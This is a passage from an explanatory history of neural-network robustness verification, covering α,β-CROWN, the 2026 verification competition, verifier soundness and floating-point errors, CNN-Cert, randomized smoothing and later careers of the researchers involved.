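Branch and bound avoids this limit by splitting the problem into cases. In the example above, a program can split on the sign of the second neuron's input. If *x*₁ − *x*₂ is positive or zero, the neuron passes it on unchanged, and CROWN's bound becomes 2*x*₂ + 2, which is at least 0. If *x*₁ − *x*₂ is negative, the neuron outputs zero, and the bound is *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2, which is at least 1. The lower of the two results is 0, the true minimum. If the constant in the margin were 2.1, the bound without splitting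 would be −0.15, which is inconclusive, but this single split would prove that the margin is at least 0.1.

The number of cases can double with every split, so the worst-case running time is still exponential. The method is practical only when quick bounds settle most cases early. α,β-CROWN, a verifier from a team that Zhang advises at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, combines the two techniques. The α stands for the adjustable slopes, and the β for a method that uses the conditions created by each split to compute the bounds. The program can also split the input region itself and process tens of thousands of regions at once on a graphics card, according to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026).

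Daniel co-wrote the original CROWN paper, which the developers of α,β-CROWN list first among the work they built on. Daniel did not help build α,β-CROWN itself.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. The organisers run all the verifiers on rented machines of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that α,β-CROWN came first in both tracks. It scored 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 points in the regular track and the full 600 in the extended track. Of the 3,373 regular-track cases, it proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182.

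Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, came second with 2,278.6 points. Its developers made it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It too uses slope optimisation in the style of α-CROWN.

Another entry, SuperSimple, gives a rough idea of how much branching adds. This deliberately minimal program searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without branching. It reported 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. The gap exaggerates the benefit of branching, because the designers of some benchmarks had removed cases that plain CROWN could already prove.

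The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to the 138 million of VGG-16, an ImageNet image classifier. Some of the VGG-16 cases were easier than that size suggests because they let only a single pixel change. The benchmark for vision transformers, a design common in modern image models, used two networks with at most 76,000 parameters each. Its designers kept them shallow and narrow to make them easier to verify.

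The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. One benchmark used six convolutional networks trained to be easier to certify. Its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out. The highest timeout rate was 14%, for a wide CIFAR-10 classifier. That network classified 85% of images correctly, but the verifier could certify only 60% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.

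### When a verifier is wrong

An error in a verifier can make its proofs wrong. In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers counted one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN in the regular track, 94 from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum. When verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed if no verifier finds one.

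The α,β-CROWN team proposed a test for this problem, SoundnessBench, which contains counterexamples that are hard to find with ordinary attacks. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every case in that year's version had a counterexample, so any reported proof probably indicated a bug.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, took the opposite approach and built 225 cases that they could prove robust by mathematics alone. Some of these exploit the single-neuron weakness. For example, one ReLU is subtracted from another that has the same input and a larger bias. The difference is never negative, but a program that bounds the two separately may compute a negative lower bound. With 600 seconds per case on ordinary processors, α,β-CROWN correctly verified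 193 cases, the most of the five verifiers tested, and NeuralSAT verified 188.

Several verifiers wrongly reported robust cases as vulnerable, for instance when the radius was 99.9% of the exact limit. The small numerical tolerances they allow were often the cause. A separate test on vulnerable networks found a more dangerous error, in which a bug made one popular verifier report some of them as robust. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

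The competition's organisers changed the rules on tolerance in 2026. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples slightly outside the permitted region, so one verifier could prove a property, another could "disprove" it, and both could count as correct. A counterexample must now lie exactly within the region. If the network's output for it meets the conditions only to within 0.0001, it still earns full points, but the organisers can't use it to penalise a verifier that reported a proof.

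Rounding can also make a certificate false, even when its proof contains no mistake. Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds after every operation. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier that bounds the margin's slope over all inputs and whose code was formally proved correct. For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. A search at the usual radii, such as an ℓ2 distance of 0.3 for MNIST, found none.

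Murray then altered the MNIST network as a malicious supplier might, adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the addition in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this hardly changes the network, and its accuracy stayed at 98.3%, but in the computer's arithmetic the large numbers magnified the rounding errors. The certifier still approved 9,549 test images at radius 0.3, but for 24 of them Murray found another image within that distance that the network classified differently. On a CIFAR-10 network with similar changes, 370 certificates, or 7.9%, failed.

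These experiments did not involve α,β-CROWN, but Murray notes that other researchers had already found false certificates that exact verifiers produced for the same reason. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want competing verifiers to produce a proof of every property they report as verified.

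## What Daniel's students did next, 2018 to 2026

Fast-Lin and CROWN were built for fully connected networks, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. They also covered only changes within a perturbation ball. From late 2018, Daniel's students worked to overcome both limits, and later worked on a different kind of certificate that works for larger networks.

### Convolutional networks

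Most image classifiers of the time were convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the image and applies the same few weights at every position. An engineer can rewrite it as a fully connected layer, but nearly all the weights in that layer's matrix are zero, and the original Fast-Lin code wastes time multiplying by them.

Akhilan Boopathy, who began working with Daniel as an undergraduate in 2018–19, led the project that avoided this. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) treats a network as a chain of blocks and derives linear upper and lower bounds for each one. When a block applies an activation function and then a convolution, its bounds are also convolutions, so the program can carry filters back through the network instead of huge matrices. A residual block adds its input to its output, which adds one term to the bound. After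 training, batch normalisation only rescales and shifts numbers, so the method rescales and shifts the bounds in the same way.

Max-pooling keeps the largest of several numbers, so its bounds depend on all of them. If *x*₁ lies between 0 and 2, and *x*₂ between 1 and 3, CNN-Cert's lower bound on the larger of the two is 0.25*x*₁ + 0.75*x*₂, and its upper bound is the same expression plus 0.75.

CNN-Cert was 17 times faster than Fast-Lin on a three-layer MNIST network, taking 0.26 seconds on average against 4.43. CNN-Cert was also up to 11 times faster than CROWN (18 seconds against 208 on an eight-layer network) and up to 366 times faster than a method that solves a dual linear program (2.3 seconds against 853 on a four-layer network).

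The comparison with Fast-Lin overstates CNN-Cert's advantage, because the original Fast-Lin code did not exploit the zeros. Boopathy and colleagues also wrote a version that did, and CNN-Cert had no advantage over it on the largest networks. On a network with eight layers and 58,240 neurons, CNN-Cert took 422 seconds and ran at only 0.6 times the speed of the improved Fast-Lin. Their formulas for running time suggest a reason. Doubling an image's width and height multiplies the running time by 4 for CNN-Cert and by 64 for the fully connected method, while doubling the number of layers multiplies it by 64 for CNN-Cert and by 4 for the fully connected method.

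For ReLU networks, CNN-Cert and CROWN certify the same radius if they bound each ReLU with the same lines, so CNN-Cert's improvements were in speed and in the range of networks it covered. The certificates were still loose. On a seven-layer network for Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, CNN-Cert certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0003, while the attack needed a perturbation of 0.4773. Each CNN-Cert calculation on that network took about 90 minutes.

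Boopathy and colleagues suggest that designers could use CNN-Cert to search for more robust architectures. In one of their comparisons, however, a network without pooling had a larger certified radius than a similar one with pooling (0.0273 against 0.0120), even though the attack needed a smaller change to fool the network without pooling (0.1240 against 0.1705). The difference in certified radius may mean only that pooling is hard to bound, not that the network without it is more robust.

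The experiments also produced new evidence against CLEVER. On a small residual network, CLEVER's average ℓ2 score was 0.70, but the attack succeeded at 0.29. CNN-Cert's certified bound was 0.07.

### Random noise and sequences

A worst-case certificate covers the case where every pixel changes in the most harmful direction at once, which random sensor noise almost never causes. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) instead bounds the probability that noise changes the answer. It takes the linear lower bound on the margin from Fast-Lin or CROWN and applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that a sum of independent, bounded random numbers strays far from its average. Suppose the lower bound is 1 at the original image and has a slope of 0.1 in each of 100 pixels. In the worst case, a change of ε per pixel lowers it by 10ε, so the certified radius is 0.1. If the pixels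 vary independently and symmetrically within ±ε, the probability that the bound reaches zero is at most exp(−1/(2ε²)), which stays below 0.01% up to about ε = 0.233.

The gain on real networks was smaller, because the linear bounds on each neuron loosen as the ball grows. At 99.99% probability, the radius rose by 76% on a two-layer MNIST network, from 0.03158 to 0.05560, but by only 11% on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. These probabilistic guarantees don't protect against an attacker, who can choose all the pixels together. For Gaussian noise the result is only approximate, because the linear bounds hold only inside the ball. Weng and colleagues limit the standard deviation to a third of the radius, which keeps any one pixel inside 99.7% of the time. But with 784 independent pixels at that limit, about 88% of noisy images have at least one pixel outside.

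Ching-Yun Ko was at the University of Hong Kong when *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) extended certified bounds to recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry a memory forward. In the common LSTM design, the network multiplies the outputs of different neurons, so two lines can no longer bound the result, and POPQORN encloses each product between two planes. On MNIST digits cut into 4 pieces, one recurrent network had an average certified ℓ∞ radius of 0.0190, and the attack needed 0.2561. With 14 pieces and the same number of neurons per step, the figures were 0.0083 and 0.2891, so the gap grew from 13-fold to 35-fold. POPQORN can also certify one word of a sentence at a time. In a question that the network classified as asking about an entity, "name" was among the three words with the smallest radii. These radii measure distance between the lists of numbers that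 represent words, so a user can't tell directly from them which word substitutions are safe.

### Rotations and colour changes

Rotating a photograph by a few degrees hardly changes how it looks to a person, but it can change many pixel values greatly. A perturbation ball big enough to contain the rotated picture also contains pictures that nobody would recognise, so certifying the whole ball is hopeless.

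Jeet Mohapatra, another of Daniel's students, led the work on this problem. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) introduces Semantify-NN, a method that puts extra layers in front of the network. These layers hold the original picture as constants and compute the altered picture from a few parameters, such as the angle of rotation. A verifier like CROWN can then bound the combined network's output over a range of angles, as if the angle were its only input.

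Hue, a colour's position on the colour wheel, is a simple example. Mohapatra and colleagues measure it from 0 to 6, so one unit is 60°. For a fully saturated colour of medium lightness with hue *h*, ordinary ReLU neurons can compute the green value exactly, as ReLU(*h*) − ReLU(*h* − 1) − ReLU(*h* − 3) + ReLU(*h* − 4). This value rises from 0 to 1 as *h* goes from 0 to 1, stays at 1 until *h* = 3, and falls back to 0 by *h* = 4.

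For example, suppose an image has two orange pixels of hue 0.5, and the classifier's margin is *G*₁ − 2*G*₂ + 1, where *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the pixels' green values. Both values start at 0.5, so the margin is 0.5. A verifier that bounds each pixel separately must allow for *G*₁ falling by ε while *G*₂ rises by ε. That would reduce the margin by 3ε, so the verifier can certify hue shifts only up to about 0.167, or 10°. But a hue shift changes both green values by the same amount. With the extra layer, the margin is 0.5 − ε for a shift of ε, so the verifier can certify every shift below 0.5, or 30°.

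The improvement was even larger on real networks. On a six-layer CIFAR-10 network, bounding each pixel separately certified an average hue shift of 1.7°, and adding the layer raised this to 21°. Splitting the range of hues into smaller intervals and certifying each one raised it to 58°. An attack that tried many hues succeeded at 87°.

Rotation is harder because each pixel's value changes very unevenly with the angle. Mohapatra and colleagues also prove that when one pass of linear bounds certifies a set of images, it certifies every blend of them too. A blend of an upright stroke and a horizontal one is a cross, which may belong to another class, so a single pass can't cover a wide range of angles. Covering the range could require splitting it into about 40,000 separate problems.

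Their solution, implicit splitting, needs less computation. It calculates each neuron's range for many narrow intervals of angle, merges those ranges, and constructs the bounding lines only once. They used 100 intervals for every half degree. For a two-layer MNIST network, this raised the average certified rotation from 0.6° to 46.2°, close to the 51.4° the attack needed. The two figures were also close for German traffic signs, at 31.5° and 33.4°, but not for a five-layer CIFAR-10 network, at 14.8° and 37.5°. Trying many angles is a strong attack because rotation has only one parameter, so most of the CIFAR-10 gap is probably due to a loose certified bound.

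Shifting a picture by whole pixels or covering part of it with a square patch leaves only a finite number of cases, so the program tests them all. Each certificate covers only the change it describes, so a certificate for rotation does not cover a picture that is rotated and also has noise added.

### Randomized smoothing and its costs

Unlike these methods, randomized smoothing can handle the large networks used for ImageNet, because it treats the network as a black box. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and returns the class that the network predicts most often. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved that if this class has probability *p* under noise of standard deviation σ, no ℓ2 change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(*p*) can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *p*. For *p* = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the guaranteed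 radius is 0.64. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and has a small chance of being wrong because the program estimates *p* from a sample.

Cohen's formula gives the radius for the worst classifier consistent with *p*, which has a single flat boundary near the input. In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) rule out some of these bad cases by also measuring how quickly *p* changes around the input. When *p* is 0.9, the radius increases most if the gradient of *p* is zero. The worst remaining classifier then has two parallel boundaries, one on each side of the input, and the radius rises from 1.28σ to about 1.64σ, or from 0.64 to 0.82 when σ = 0.5.

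Such cases must be uncommon, because the ℓ2 improvement on CIFAR-10 was marginal. The gains were larger in the ℓ1 norm and for changes to the red channel alone, since the new certified region is no longer a sphere and extends further in some directions than others. Smoothing with uniform noise still gave better ℓ1 certificates but does poorly in the ℓ2 norm.

Estimating the full gradient would take about 10 billion noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion of an ImageNet photograph. Mohapatra and colleagues instead estimated only the gradient's size in certain norms, using 200,000 copies for CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million for ImageNet. This shortcut doesn't work for the ℓ∞ norm, where 4 million copies brought only a small improvement.

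Other researchers had proved that certificates based on *p* alone must have small ℓ∞ radii in high dimensions if the classifier is to stay accurate. Mohapatra and colleagues show that this limit does not apply to methods that also use derivatives. All the derivatives of a Gaussian-smoothed classifier at one point together determine the classifier everywhere, so in principle they also determine its exact safe region. In practice, even the first derivative takes a lot of computation to estimate, and they call their method a proof of concept. They also warn that a certificate can create false confidence, because a network may give the same wrong answer throughout the certified region.

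Earlier that year, the same six researchers had shown in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko et al., 2020) that smoothing itself can shrink the region in which a class wins the vote. Suppose a class occupies the interval from −1 to 1 on a line and a rival class occupies the rest. With σ = 1, a noisy copy of a point near the edge usually lands outside the interval, so the class wins only between about −0.93 and 0.93. With σ = 1.5, the class never wins, because it gets only 49.5% of the votes even at the midpoint.

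Larger radii require more noise, so the strongest certificates come with the most shrinkage. These are average results for CIFAR-10 classifiers, which Mohapatra and colleagues trained on images with the same level of noise:

| Noise σ | Accuracy, worst class | Accuracy, best class | Certified radius, correct answers only | Certified radius, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
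| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

In the last column, a wrong answer counts as a radius of zero. By that measure, raising σ above 0.5 brought no benefit. The radius for correct answers kept growing, but only because it leaves out the images the classifier got wrong. Accuracy also fell more for some classes than for others. In one example with σ = 1.00, the classifier recognised 68% of ships but only 22% of cats.

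Training on noisy images reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. When Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed networks trained without noise, using σ = 0.5, accuracy fell to zero on more than three quarters of the CIFAR-10 classes. Another paper from the same month, *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020), likewise describes smoothing as a trade-off between certification and accuracy.

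### Language models and later careers

Ko later moved to MIT and turned from classifiers to language models. *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to make a model's output less toxic without retraining the model or adding a second one to evaluate the output. Daniel is the last author, and the paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025.

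A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. The method, Self-disciplined Autoregressive Sampling, first finds a linear boundary between toxic and non-toxic text in the model's internal representations. As the model writes, the method checks where each possible next token would place the text relative to that boundary, and shifts probability towards tokens that keep the text on the non-toxic side. In tests on GPT-2 Large, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, it reduced toxicity substantially and performed about as well as the leading methods of the time.

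The distance to the boundary plays a role similar to the margin in the earlier papers, but here it has no proven bound. The method makes toxic text less likely on average but has no worst-case certificate, so some prompt may still produce toxic text. The boundary is also an estimate learned from examples. Other groups have continued with the idea that a model can correct itself. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) have the model detect and rewrite toxic passages in its own text, then use the results to refine the model.

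Ko went to IBM, and Boopathy stayed at MIT to do graduate research with the neuroscientist Ila Fiete on how neural networks learn and generalise. Sijia Liu left IBM for Michigan State University, where Liu's group studies machine unlearning, the removal of particular data or knowledge from a trained model.

Weng became a professor at the University of California San Diego. Weng's group still works on robustness, but much of its research is about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. Weng and the doctoral student Tuomas Oikarinen developed CLIP-Dissect, which automatically labels individual neurons in a vision network with the concepts they respond to.
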